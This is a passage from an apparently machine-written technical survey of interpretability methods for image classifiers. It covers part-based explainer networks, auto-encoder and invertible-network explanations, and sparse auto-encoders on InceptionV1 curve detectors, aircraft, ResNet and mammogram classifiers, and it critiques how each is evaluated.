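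The two headline results, the most part-like units and the best-preserved accuracy, therefore come from different experiments. VGG16 on birds has the lowest instability and the highest p, but it makes more than five times as many errors as the original classifier. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this does not establish a trade-off between part-like units and accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also assigned units to body parts, and in one explainer they counted 58 for a bird's head, 167 for the neck and 243 for the torso. The filter loss treats each unit separately, and the explainer has no equivalent of the XNN's pull-away term, so hundreds of units could be nearly redundant.

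The value of p measures average activity, not information. A track that produced the same strong pattern for every photograph could have a high p while telling the decoder nothing about any particular photograph. *Unsupervised Learning of Neural Networks to Explain Neural Networks* (Zhang, Yang and Wu, 2019), a short account of the same work, nevertheless takes the 0.96 for VGG16 on birds to mean that object parts account for about 96% of the classifier's feature information. Also, p barely changes between animals. It is 0.80 or 0.81 for all six with VGG-M, and 0.90 or 0.91 with VGG-S. If p showed how far a classifier relies on parts, one would expect birds and cows to differ at least a little. Instead, p seems to depend more on the network and the training settings.

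### When a score repeats the training goal

The filter loss is low when each map has one peak, whereas location instability is low when that peak stays at a consistent distance from the landmarks across images. A unit could therefore have a low loss but high instability. But both measures concern the position of a single peak, and the explainer's training concentrates activity at one, so a good instability score may show only that the training worked.

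In the 2017 experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured an instability of 0.088 to 0.096 for the retrained classifiers on the Pascal-Part animals, taken one at a time, and 0.065 to 0.076 on birds. The explainers scored about the same, with 0.090 to 0.097 on the animals and 0.049 to 0.091 on birds. The loss created the part-like neurons in the retrained classifiers, so a similar score cannot show whether the explainers' parts came from the classifier or from the loss.

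The journal version separates the effects of the mask and the filter loss, again in retrained classifiers. With the mask alone, Zhang and colleagues found an average instability of 0.089 to 0.094 on the six Pascal-Part animals. Adding the filter loss made practically no difference, giving 0.088 to 0.096. The loss helped in the first of the two interpretable layers, where VGG16's instability was 0.139 originally, 0.134 with the mask and 0.126 with both. The mask may have a large effect in the second layer because this layer receives little more than the peaks that survive masking in the first. If many of those peaks fall on the same spot, such as the middle of the animal, the second layer's peaks will tend to fall there too, whether or not any unit detects a part.

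Depth also contributes to the explainer's lower instability. The explainer's units are two convolutional layers above its input, but the classifier neurons in the comparison are only one layer above it. When Zhang and colleagues added one ordinary convolutional layer to VGG16, with no mask and no filter loss, its instability on birds fell from 0.137 to 0.097, nearly half of the drop to the explainer's 0.049. The added layer learned from class labels and the explainer did not, so the effect of depth on the explainer may differ somewhat, but a fair baseline would have the same number of layers as the explainer.

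*Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same group with Quanshi Zhang as corresponding author, points out that neurons trained with the filter loss can represent only parts in "ball-like areas", and that the measures in the earlier retraining work can assess only such parts. A classifier might also recognise animals by a long flank or a stretch of background, but the filter loss would discourage a unit for either, and the measures could not score it properly. The journal version had already acknowledged that location instability fails for animals like snakes, because the distance between head and tail keeps changing, and called the evaluation of such neurons an open problem.

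The paper's pictures of its units have a similar weakness. They compare the explainer's maps after masking with maps from a classifier that has no mask, so some of the contrast between the explainer's tidy spots and the classifier's scattered patches would appear whatever the units had learned.

Another measure, less closely tied to the loss, counts how often the region that activates a neuron overlaps an outlined body part by more than a fifth of their combined area. By this measure, retraining improved VGG16's average on the six animals from 0.495 to 0.770, which suggests that the method does more than produce isolated peaks. However, these maps had also passed through the mask, and Zhang and colleagues did not report the measure for explainers.

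### Does reconstruction prevent invention?

The designers' main safeguard against invented parts is the decoder, which has to rebuild fc6 and fc7 from the explainer's units. These units can only draw on what the classifier's layer contains, and units with no bearing on what the classifier computes next would not help the decoder. The ordinary track is a second safeguard. Zhang and colleagues included it to reduce the risk of "over-interpreting textures or noises as parts", because information that does not fit the part templates can pass through it instead. For AlexNet on birds, p was 0.58, so nearly half of the activity still came through the ordinary track even though two terms of the loss pushed p up. This is some evidence that the second safeguard works.

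These safeguards protect information, but the same information can be divided into units in more than one way, as with the XNN's two goldfinch units. An explainer with separate units for the head and the torso could rebuild fc6 and fc7 well even if the classifier's neurons respond only to mixtures of the two. The parts would then at least be present as directions in the layer. But the interpretable track is itself a small convolutional network with two layers of filters, so it could also build a head detector from eye-like and beak-like patterns that the classifier never combines in that way.

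Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of the explainer with a classification loss in place of the reconstruction loss, so that it learned from labels instead of from the classifier's higher layers. On birds, its error was lower than the original classifier's for all four networks, for example 0.90% against 1.09% for VGG16. They rightly do not treat this version as an explanation of the classifier, but it shows that a network built from masked, part-like units can classify these images well without copying how the classifier does it. Low error in a standard explainer is therefore weak evidence that the classifier works through parts.

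Direct studies of classifiers have found fewer part detectors than the explainer's hundreds of head, neck and torso units might suggest. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) turned the neurons of an AlexNet trained for object detection into part detectors and tested them on Pascal-Part. The test was generous, because they corrected the size and position of each detection and searched for the best combination of neurons for each part. Even so, detectors emerged for only 34 of 105 parts, mostly large or distinctive ones such as torsos, heads and wheels. When people looked at the images that activated each neuron most, they linked an average of 7% of the neurons to a part of any given object class. Using their own measure, Shen and colleagues found that neurons in ordinary classifiers covered parts hardly more consistently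 than maps shuffled at random between images.

These results do not refute the explainer, which was built because single neurons mix several things. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also did find detectors for some parts, including heads and torsos. But the results make it less likely that the classifier already had separate detectors for the explainer to uncover. A later explainer network, in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively* (2019), avoids the problem by using visual concepts that people can choose in advance, so it can neither create its own parts nor discover new ones.

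The deciding control would be to train the same explainer on a classifier with random weights, with the copied layers random too. If its units were just as stable, the parts would have to come from the photographs and the explainer's design. This is a real possibility, since Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, located CUB birds correctly in 41.8% of images with an untrained network, against 44.8% with a trained one. If instability stayed high, the trained layer would be contributing something the explainer cannot supply by itself. The appendix to the 2018 paper has no such control. Its additional comparisons are with the layer the explainer takes as input and with the version trained on labels, and both start from a classifier already trained to recognise animals.

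## Auto-encoders that turn units back into images

Qi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues inferred a unit's meaning from where it was active. Around 2020, two other groups built auto-encoders whose units can be turned back into images, so that a person can change a unit and see how the image changes. A group at the University of Naples Federico II built auto-encoders for images and placed the decoders in front of the classifier. A group at Heidelberg University rewrote the classifier's own activation vectors and later added a separate network that turns them into images.

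### Dictionaries of strokes and sleeves

The Naples group started with dictionaries whose atoms are themselves small pictures. In 2019, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, in *Explaining classification systems using sparse dictionaries*, learned such atoms from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothes. An image is then roughly a sum of atoms, each with a weight of zero or more. To explain why a classifier gave image x the label c, they searched for the code h that maximises

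log P(c | Vh) − λ₁‖Vh − x‖² + λ₂S(h)

Here Vh is the picture rebuilt from the atoms, P(c | Vh) is the probability the classifier assigns to label c for that picture, and S(h) measures how sparse the code is. The atoms with the largest weights form the explanation. For a "7" they were straight lines, and for a shirt they included the sleeves.

The first term in this search favours atoms that raise the classifier's confidence, so the rebuilt image may be a more typical 7 than the original image. Its atoms may therefore not be the ones that mattered when the classifier labelled the original.

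In *Middle-Level Features for the Explanation of Classification Systems by Sparse Dictionary Methods*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2020) ran the same search for a second label to answer "why not" questions. For a 4 that might have been a 9, the second search added a horizontal line at the top, which would help close the loop of a 9. They also cut the dictionary from 200 atoms to 25, because near-duplicate atoms would otherwise split the credit. They conceded that there is no standard criterion for whether an atom is understandable, and that the images used to learn the dictionary should usually overlap with the classifier's training images.

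### Placing a decoder in front of the classifier

*A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (Apicella, Giugliano et al., 2020) replaced the search with a direct calculation on the original image. *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems* (Apicella, Giugliano et al., 2022) extended this method to other auto-encoders and named the result General MLF Explanations (GMLF). MLF stands for "middle-level input feature", the papers' term for a property of the image that a person finds easier to grasp than pixels. The auto-encoder receives only the image, not an activation vector.

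Let M be the classifier, E the encoder and D the decoder. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the image to get the class scores, y = M(x).
2. Encode the image, h = E(x).
3. Decode it again and compute the residual, r = x − D(h), which is everything the decoder failed to rebuild.
4. Join the decoder to the classifier, giving a longer network that computes M(D(h) + r) from h.
5. Trace the class score back through the classifier and the decoder, so that each unit of h receives a share of it.

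Adding the residual in step 4 gives the classifier the exact original image, so it returns its original score. Without the residual, the explanation would concern a blurred copy. For step 5, Apicella and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the class score and works backwards one layer at a time, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it according to how much each contributed. It normally stops at the pixels, which gives a heat map, but in GMLF it continues through the decoder and stops at the units.

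Apicella and colleagues contrast this with LIME, a popular method that hides random combinations of image regions, records the classifier's scores and fits a weighted sum to them. LIME's explanation describes the weighted sum, which may behave differently from the classifier. GMLF doesn't need a substitute model because it passes relevance through the classifier itself.

### Segments, nested segments and ten face units

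In the simplest version of GMLF, a segmentation algorithm divides a photograph into regions, and each region becomes a unit. The decoder's weights are the regions' pixels, and the code is a list of ones. Adding the regions together reproduces the photograph exactly, so the residual is zero.

This is an auto-encoder only in form. Nothing is learned, and each photograph has its own decoder, so the third unit of one photograph has no connection to the third unit of another. Apicella and colleagues' 2020 dictionary paper criticised LIME's regions for the same reason. Each pixel also belongs to only one region, so a region's relevance is essentially the total of an ordinary heat map inside its outline. Like the flicker's heat map, the relevance doesn't show whether colour or shape mattered.

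Nested segments divide each region into smaller ones. The decoder has a layer for each level of detail, with a weight of 1 where a small region lies inside a larger one and 0 elsewhere. Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues applied this to photographs of birds and cars in a workshop paper, *Explanations in terms of Hierarchically organised Middle Level Features*. For a bald eagle, the most relevant large region was the head, and the most relevant parts of the head were the plumage and beak. For a flamingo, the sky was the second most relevant region after the body, which suggests that the classifier used the background as well as the bird.

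In two examples from the 2022 paper, the classifier VGG16 misclassified a dog in a wig as a poodle, and a cat whose head was close to a shirt collar as a bow tie. The relevant regions suggested that the wig and the position of the cat's head caused the errors. Both explanations are plausible, but Apicella and colleagues offer them as probable causes and did not test them separately, for example by photographing the dog without its wig.

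The third code comes from a variational auto-encoder, which does learn its units from data. Its encoder gives a range of values for each unit instead of a single number, and training pushes these ranges towards a standard bell curve. Apicella and colleagues used a version called β-VAE, which strengthens this pressure to encourage units to vary independently. They trained a β-VAE with ten units on photographs from the Aberdeen collection of faces, to explain a VGG16 they had fine-tuned to label faces male or female. When they varied the two most relevant units and decoded the results, properties such as hair length and style appeared to change.

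### Filling regions with noise

To test whether the relevant units really mattered, Apicella and colleagues replaced the regions of an image with random noise, starting with the most relevant, and measured the fall in the classifier's score after each step. The summary figure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × average over images of Σ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 0 to L

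Here f is the score for the original label, x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and L is the number of replacements. Suppose an image has three regions and a score of 0.9. If the score falls to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 as noise replaces the regions one by one, the drops are 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the AOPC is 2.1/4, or about 0.53. If a worse ranking gives scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the AOPC is 1.1/4, or about 0.28. Both rankings end with the same image, so the AOPC measures how early the score falls.

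Apicella and colleagues report these averages for 100 images from STL-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles, and 50 Aberdeen faces:

| Method | STL-10 | Aberdeen |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.042 | 0.014 |
| GMLF, flat segments | 0.598 | 0.571 |
| GMLF, nested segments | 0.732 | 0.661 |
| GMLF, variational auto-encoder | 0.595 | – |

The variational figure is not comparable with the others, because noise in a segment changes only that part of the image, while noise in a variational unit can change the whole decoded picture. The paper lists this figure with the STL-10 results but describes the variational experiments only for the Aberdeen faces.

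LIME's scores are surprisingly low. If noise eventually covers the whole image, an AOPC of 0.042 would require the classifier to stay confident until almost nothing was left, which is hard to believe even if the regions were covered in random order. Apicella and colleagues do not explain the gap, and they conclude that GMLF's performance is comparable to LIME's, which does not fit the table. It is also hard to interpret why nested segments score better than flat ones, because the two versions may cut the image into regions of different sizes, and larger regions remove more of the image at each step.

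The noise hides part of the image, but it also adds edges and colours that are rare in the ordinary photographs used to train VGG16. A score may fall partly because of these additions.

The AOPC also cannot measure whether a unit is recognisable. A plain grid of squares could score well if the squares were ranked well. In 2019, Apicella and colleagues planned to test how people perceive and interpret their explanations, but neither the 2020 papers nor the 2022 paper reports a user study. The claim that these features reduce the user's work therefore depends on the examples the group chose to print.

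### Evidence in the residual

The residual is zero for segments, so it causes no problem there, but for the variational code and the dictionaries it can contain the evidence that the classifier used. Apicella and colleagues write it as a function of the code, x − D(h), but in the joined network it must stay constant when h changes. Otherwise it would cancel every change in the decoder's output, and the classifier would always receive x. They therefore implement it as a list of constants, which takes no input from the units.

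If an image has two pixels, x = (5, 3), and a classifier's score is the first pixel plus twice the second, the score is 11. If an auto-encoder with a single unit rebuilds the image as (4, 0), it leaves a residual of (1, 3). The unit then accounts for 4 points of the score and the residual for 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. GMLF reports relevance only for units, so the explanation omits almost two thirds of the score.

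Something similar could happen with the faces. Ten units can capture broad properties such as hair length, but probably not stubble or skin texture. If VGG16 relied on stubble, most of the evidence would be in the residual, and hair length might still rank first among the units. Apicella and colleagues do not report the size of the residual or its share of the score, either of which would have shown how serious the problem is.

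The constant residual also complicates interventions, because it comes from the original photograph. If someone changes the code to shorten a woman's hair and then adds the residual, the fine outlines of her original hair return, and the classifier would receive an image that mixes the two hairstyles.

LRP poses another problem for variational units because it divides relevance according to each unit's contribution, so a unit with a value of zero gets none. In a variational code, zero represents a typical value, such as medium-length hair, rather than the absence of a property. A face with medium-length hair could therefore get no relevance for hair length even if longer or shorter hair would change the label.

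### The "short-circuit" argument

Apicella and colleagues consider it a strength that their units are independent of the classifier. In the workshop paper, they object to methods that derive visual concepts from the classifier's own hidden layers. They argue that this can create "an unsafe short-circuit" and that an unreliable classifier could then produce false concepts.

If a classifier has learned to recognise boats partly by the water around them, an auto-encoder trained on its hidden layer might learn one unit for boats and water together. A user who took this unit for a boat detector would misread both the photograph and the classifier. A segmentation algorithm that separates the hull from the sea does not use the classifier, so the classifier's association of boats with water cannot affect its segments.

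But someone investigating this classifier would want to find this confusion. A unit that merges boats with water describes the hidden layer well, even though it describes the photograph badly. Units learned without the classifier cannot reveal such a merger, because their training does not depend on the layer. The β-VAE would have the same ten units if VGG16 had random weights, and only their relevance would change. GMLF can give evidence that the score depends on hair length in the image, but not that any hidden layer represents hair length as a separate property. It also cannot discover a property for which its auto-encoder has no unit.

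The Naples group is right that people may give a unit in the XNN, or in other auto-encoders trained on hidden layers, a more sensible name than its behavior justifies. Checking units against independent labels or edited images addresses that risk while keeping access to the layer.

### A mapping that loses nothing

Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) worked directly on the hidden layer in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. Their network T turns an activation vector into a code of the same length, and running T backwards recovers the vector exactly, so T works like an auto-encoder with no reconstruction error. The code consists of groups of units called factors, one for each chosen concept, plus a residual factor for everything else. Unlike the fixed residual in GMLF, this residual is part of the code, so researchers can change it and measure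 the effect.

Most neural networks cannot run backwards, because different inputs can give the same output. T avoids this with coupling layers, which split the vector into two halves, a and b, and use each half to rescale and shift the other:

a′ = a × s₁(b) + t₁(b)

b′ = b × s₂(a′) + t₂(a′)

The functions s and t can be ordinary neural networks, as long as s is never zero. For example, let a = 3, b = 2, s₁(b) = b, t₁(b) = 1, s₂(a′) = 1 and t₂(a′) = a′. Then a′ = 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 and b′ = 2 + 7 = 9. Subtracting 7 from 9 recovers b = 2, and then (7 − 1)/2 gives a = 3. Esser and colleagues stacked 6 or 12 such blocks, with fixed shuffles in between so that different entries mix.

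Invertibility alone does not give any factor a meaning, so Esser and colleagues trained T with pairs of images that share a concept, such as two photographs of the same kind of animal. The factor for that concept should have similar values for both images, while the other factors should be unrelated. If p and q are the codes of the two images and F is the shared concept, the part of the loss that depends on the second image includes

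‖q_F − 0.9 p_F‖² / 0.19 + Σ ‖q_k‖² over the other factors k

Suppose each factor has one unit and p_F = 1. A matching value of q_F = 0.9 adds nothing to the loss, whereas q_F = −1 adds 1.9²/0.19 = 19. In any other factor, a value of −1 adds only 1, whatever the first image's value is. Another term prevents T from lowering the loss by shrinking every code towards zero.

Collecting pairs for each concept can be laborious, so Esser and colleagues also let the user define a concept with two sketches, for example one with round curves and one with angular shapes. A style-transfer algorithm redraws the training images in both styles, and the redrawn images serve as pairs that differ in roundness. Defining a concept this way is easy, but the algorithm may also change line thickness or texture, and the "roundness" factor would then encode those changes too.

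### Moving one factor at a time

Esser and colleagues tested T on a classifier for randomly coloured MNIST digits. The classifier was about 97% accurate, and T converted the 64 activations just before its output layer into factors for digit, colour and the residual. The researchers changed one factor at a time in small random steps, ran T backwards after each step and passed the altered activations to the classifier's output layer. Changing the digit factor often changed the predicted label, while changing the colour factor had almost no effect.

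They found a related difference before training T. To decide how many units each factor needed, they measured how strongly activation vectors correlate between images that share a concept. This gave 22 units for digit and 11 for colour in the classifier, but 12 for digit and 19 for colour in an auto-encoder trained to rebuild the images, which has to preserve colour.

The second classifier was a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, trained to recognise kinds of animals from their faces. Here T had factors for greyscale, roundness and the residual. Changing the greyscale factor made little difference, but changing roundness often changed the predicted label. Esser and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies to some degree on the shape of contours.

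These interventions act on the classifier more directly than anything in GMLF, because the altered vectors pass through the classifier's remaining layer without being decoded into a picture. They show that moving the activation vector in a certain way affects the label, but not that the classifier stores roundness as a separate quantity, since T could have built that quantity itself, like the explainer of Zhang and colleagues. The user also has to choose the concepts in advance. Esser and colleagues describe a version that doesn't need image pairs, but they evaluated it on image auto-encoders, not classifiers.

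### Picturing what a layer discards

An activation vector from one layer of a classifier usually fits many different images, because the classifier has discarded details that don't matter for the label. In *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) therefore generated many images for each vector. They first trained an ordinary auto-encoder whose code is detailed enough to rebuild images. They then trained an invertible network to produce this code from the classifier's activation vector and a list of random numbers that stands for the discarded details. Drawing new random numbers for the same vector gives different images, which should share the information that the layer preserves and vary in what it has discarded.

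Rombach and colleagues applied this to FaceNet, a network that turns photographs of faces into vectors for identifying people. They generated 250 pictures for each of 100 faces at several layers. The pictures varied more at deeper layers, especially in head pose, as one would expect from a network that recognises people from any angle. But glasses remained visible even at the deepest layers. The researchers concluded that FaceNet encodes glasses as part of a person's identity and may fail to recognise people who put them on.

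They also followed SqueezeNet, a small classifier, as it learned to recognise coloured digits. After 4,000 training steps, its activation vectors accounted for 38.4% of the variation in the background-colour factor and 2.6% in the digit factor. After 36,000 steps, the figures were 2.8% and 36.1%. The hidden layer had lost most of the colour information, rather than keeping it for the output layer to ignore.

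### Details that a decoder supplies

A picture can be realistic without being faithful. Rombach and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a set of generated pictures with real ones and is lower when the set is more realistic. For AlexNet, their pictures scored 23.6 when generated from a convolutional layer and 27.4 when generated from only the final class probabilities. An older method that decodes the vector directly scored 25.2 and 352.6 on the same inputs. Rombach and colleagues' pictures were almost as realistic when generated from the class probabilities, which contain far less information about the original photograph than the convolutional layer does, so the decoder and the random numbers must supply most of the missing detail.

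The clearest case is a test of whether ResNet-50 recognises objects by texture. Rombach and colleagues gave the network patches of pure texture and decoded its activation vectors with BigGAN, an image generator already trained on ImageNet. BigGAN produced complete pictures of objects from the right classes. The patches contained no object outlines, so the outlines must have come from BigGAN. The vectors contributed enough information to identify the class.

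Details can also stay constant across samples without being in the activation vector. If every training photograph of a face shows two eyes, every generated face will have two eyes, whether or not the layer represents them. Details that are strongly correlated in the data can stay constant for a similar reason. When Esser and colleagues increased the "beardiness" of four faces in an auto-encoder's code, three of them also changed gender, because few women in the training photographs had beards. So if a layer preserved only gender, the samples could still consistently show or lack a beard.

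This complicates another FaceNet test, in which Rombach and colleagues edited one factor of a face, decoded the result and measured how far FaceNet's vector moved. Changing gender or glasses moved it the most. But in their printed examples, changing gender also changed hair length, so FaceNet may have responded partly to hair. The Naples group's pictures of hair length and style have the same weakness. They come from a decoder trained on faces alone, and a unit that lengthens the hair may also alter the jaw or skin in ways that affect the classifier.

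Some of the Heidelberg comparisons avoid this problem by keeping the decoder fixed. Rombach and colleagues used BigGAN for two versions of ResNet-50, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on photographs redrawn in different styles to make texture unreliable. With the second version, pure textures no longer gave recognisable objects, while redrawn images and sketches did. BigGAN was the same in both cases, so the difference is strong evidence about the classifiers. They also tested a photograph of a Siamese cat with tiny alterations that made ResNet-101 label it a mountain lion. When they kept the random numbers that fit the original photograph and swapped in the altered photograph's activation vector, the decoded animal looked more like a mountain lion in deeper layers. Each picture still contains fur and whiskers from the decoder, but the changes between pictures follow the activation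 vector.

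## Sparse auto-encoders on networks trained to classify

In 2024, researchers began to train sparse auto-encoders with hundreds or thousands of units on the hidden layers of classifiers, without choosing any concepts in advance. InceptionV1 was a useful place to start because another group had already spent months studying a few of its neurons by hand, so researchers could compare the new units with those findings.

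### Ten neurons that detect curves

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2020) examines ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves of one orientation, and its response weakens as the curve rotates away from that orientation.

Many of the photographs that most strongly activated neuron 379 showed clocks, so these photographs alone could not establish whether it detected curves or clocks. Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. The group estimated that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activity. Many of the other images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

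The group also drew its own curves, with a known orientation and radius and without surrounding objects such as clocks. Some of these drawings excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Changing the colour or brightness made little difference. The neurons responded weakly to sharp angles and more strongly as the researchers rounded the angles into curves. But barely visible changes in a drawing could move the response by several standard deviations.

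A tuning curve, a tool borrowed from neuroscience, is a graph of a neuron's response as one property of the stimulus changes. Each of the ten neurons has a tuning curve for orientation with a single hump, and where one neuron's response fades, a neighbour's usually begins. *Curve Circuits*, a sequel from 2021, worked out from the network's weights how the neurons detect curves, then built neurons by hand on the same principles. These responded to drawn curves much as the originals did.

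When Cammarata and colleagues plotted the ten tuning curves around a circle, they found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, where few of the neurons responded. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to two very different orientations, partly explain the gaps because they help to cover them. InceptionV1 might have been worse at detecting the remaining orientations, or it might have detected them with combinations of neurons that nobody had recognised as curve detectors.

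### Filling the gaps

Gorton trained auto-encoders with an L1 penalty on InceptionV1's five earliest layers, using activation vectors from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. Plain backgrounds produce little activity, so Gorton gave positions with stronger activity a higher chance of selection. The dictionaries had two units per neuron in the first layer, four in the next two and eight in the last two. The last two layers consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton used one branch from each. In mixed3b, Gorton used the branch with 5-by-5 filters, where earlier work had found most of the curve neurons. This branch has 96 neurons, so its dictionary had 768 units.

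To identify curve units, Gorton repeated the test with drawn curves of varying orientation and radius and recorded each unit's response in standard deviations. Some units closely matched the known neurons. Others responded most to orientations for which no single neuron had a strong response.

This is better evidence than a gallery of the photographs that activate a unit most. With hundreds of units to choose from, someone can usually find a few whose top photographs have something in common, and name those units afterwards. Here, anyone could have listed the missing orientations from the 2020 plots before Gorton trained the auto-encoder, and the new units might have failed to cover them. The drawings also rule out many accidental associations, because a unit that responds to clocks or wheels would not respond to a bare curve.

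Gorton's result is strong evidence that mixed3b carries information about the missing orientations, but weaker evidence about how many curve detectors it has. Gorton plots only a subset of the new curve units, as examples, and gives no systematic count. Orientation is also continuous, so a unit can fill a gap without corresponding to a separate detector in the classifier. Suppose one neuron prefers curves at 0 degrees and another prefers curves at 40 degrees. Each responds with 1 to its preferred curve, 0 to the other's, and 0.6 to a curve at 20 degrees. A unit that weights both neurons by 0.71 responds with 0.71 at 0 and 40 degrees, but 0.85 at 20 degrees. It looks like a detector for 20 degrees, and a larger dictionary might add units for 10 and 30 degrees.

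### Splitting a neuron with two meanings

Gorton also looked at neuron 359, one of the double curve neurons. The auto-encoder reconstructed it mainly from three units: two that each responded to one of the orientations, and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third unit was a failure of the auto-encoder and trained two more auto-encoders with a heavier L1 penalty. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve unit fell, while those of the two single-curve units grew.

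The split shows that the layer distinguishes the two kinds of curve, since the auto-encoder has no other source of information. But the trend does not prove that the double unit was a mistake. An L1 penalty favours this change whatever the classifier does, because the penalty is smaller for one unit that points in the combined direction than for two units that represent the same input together.

Restricting the auto-encoder to one branch also affected which units it found. When Gorton later trained on all of mixed3b, even the most concentrated units had only about 80% of their positive weight in the 5-by-5 branch. Curve units were among the most concentrated, but many others were spread across branches, and an auto-encoder trained on one branch would miss them. *Uncovering Branch-specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the work to five later layers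 and found examples of units concentrated in one branch there too.

Curves are also an easy case. Cammarata and colleagues had found curve neurons in every vision network they examined in detail, and mixed3b is still many layers away from the class scores. Gorton did not change any units to test whether later layers depend on them, and a unit can fit the expected family perfectly even if later layers get their information about curves from some other combination of neurons.

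### Cockpits, struts and landing gear

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the last feature layer of a classifier and tested whether the auto-encoder's units affect the classifier's output. The classifier was ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network that Sharma fine-tuned on 70 families of aircraft, such as the Boeing 737. It reached 92.2% accuracy on test photographs. Its last feature layer produces a 7-by-7 grid of activation vectors with 768 entries each, which the classifier averages before computing the class scores. Sharma trained an auto-encoder with 8,192 units on these vectors, and it accounted for 99.8% of their variance on test photographs.

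Sharma inspected the 100 units with the strongest top activations and picked eight that seemed interpretable. They included units for the cockpits of old warplanes, the struts between a biplane's wings, the windows of business jets, and flap track fairings (the pods under a wing that cover the flap mechanism). None of the eight represented only one part. For example, a landing-gear unit also responded to engines, and all of its 50 strongest patches came from Boeing 737s, so "the lower half of a 737" would describe it equally well.

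None of the eight units was for backgrounds or airline markings. This is little evidence about whether the classifier uses them, because Sharma cropped the photographs closely around the aircraft and chose units that covered a range of aircraft features.

For each unit, Sharma took the 50 patches that activated it most strongly and blurred the photograph, either at the patch alone or across the surrounding 3-by-3 block. Separately, Sharma set the unit to zero, decoded the altered code and ran the rest of the classifier on the result. Sharma compared each change with the same change to a random patch or unit, and measured the effect of zeroing against the auto-encoder's unaltered reconstruction to exclude reconstruction error.

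| Change | Fall in correct class's score | Same change, random patch or unit | Labels changed | Labels changed, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Blur a 3-by-3 block | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% | 4.5% |
| Zero the unit at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Zero the unit everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% | 0% |

The units clearly pick out regions that matter to the classifier, although the comparison with random blocks slightly favors them. A random block may fall on the sky in a corner of the crop, while a unit's strongest patch is usually on the aircraft. Random blocks on the aircraft would have been a stricter control.

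However, a region can matter to the classifier even when the unit that describes it matters little. Of the eight units, the one for flap track fairings had the most important region, and blurring that region changed 54% of the labels. Yet zeroing the unit everywhere lowered the score by only 0.012, the smallest effect of the eight. Blurring removes everything the classifier can see in the region, including what hundreds of other units describe.

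Sharma concludes that the classifier's evidence is spread over many units and positions. That is plausible, but the auto-encoder may have caused some of this spread. If it divides landing gear among ten similar units, removing any one of them will have little effect, even if the classifier treats landing gear as a single thing. Sharma does not report how many units are active at once, which would help to show how finely the auto-encoder divides the evidence.

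The table also suggests that the units are less local than names such as "strut" or "cockpit" imply. Zeroing a unit everywhere had about 14 times the effect of zeroing it at its strongest position. Because the classifier averages over positions, the effects should roughly add up, so a typical unit would have to be active at 14 or more of the 49 positions.

### A church unit and a tower unit

Single units had much larger effects in *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025), but most of these units stood for whole classes. Flovik fine-tuned ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes and trained an auto-encoder on the 512 numbers just before the output layer. The encoder had no ReLU or TopK rule, so units could be negative, and only an L1 penalty kept the code sparse. For each class, one unit tended to dominate.

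Flovik tested the units by editing the classifier's output weights, shrinking the weight on each neuron in proportion to the size of that neuron's entry in the unit's atom. Suppressing the "church" unit this way cut accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left the other classes almost unchanged. The effect was similar with ten auto-encoders trained from different starting points, even though their units varied.

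The church unit does not explain how the classifier recognises a church. Just before its output layer, an accurate classifier of ten classes must already separate churches from the other classes, so a unit for "church" nearly repeats the label. This resembles the degenerate solution that Qi and colleagues designed the XNN to avoid. Flovik also suppressed the class equally well without an auto-encoder, using only the activation vector of one church photograph and an adaptation of ROME, a method for editing the weights of language models.

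A weaker unit is more informative about mid-level concepts. It responded to tower-like shapes in photographs of both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly changed accuracy on churches, and strengthening it raised accuracy on petrol pumps. Flovik suggests that suppression had little effect on churches because the classifier has other evidence for them, such as stained glass, but did not test this by removing that evidence as well.

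Flovik found that suppressing the tower unit slightly raised accuracy on chain saws and that strengthening it lowered accuracy. Flovik takes this to mean that the classifier treats towers as evidence against chain saws. But the edit may have affected chain saws directly, because it changes the weights of whole neurons, which also carry information unrelated to towers.

### Groups of units in mammograms

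If the evidence is spread over many units, it makes sense to change several together. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) did this with a network for breast X-rays. The network first learned to match mammograms with radiology reports, and was then trained further on labelled images to produce one classifier for suspicious calcifications (small calcium deposits) and another for masses. Nakka trained an auto-encoder with 16,384 units on the last layer of the calcification classifier and also used it for the other versions of the network.

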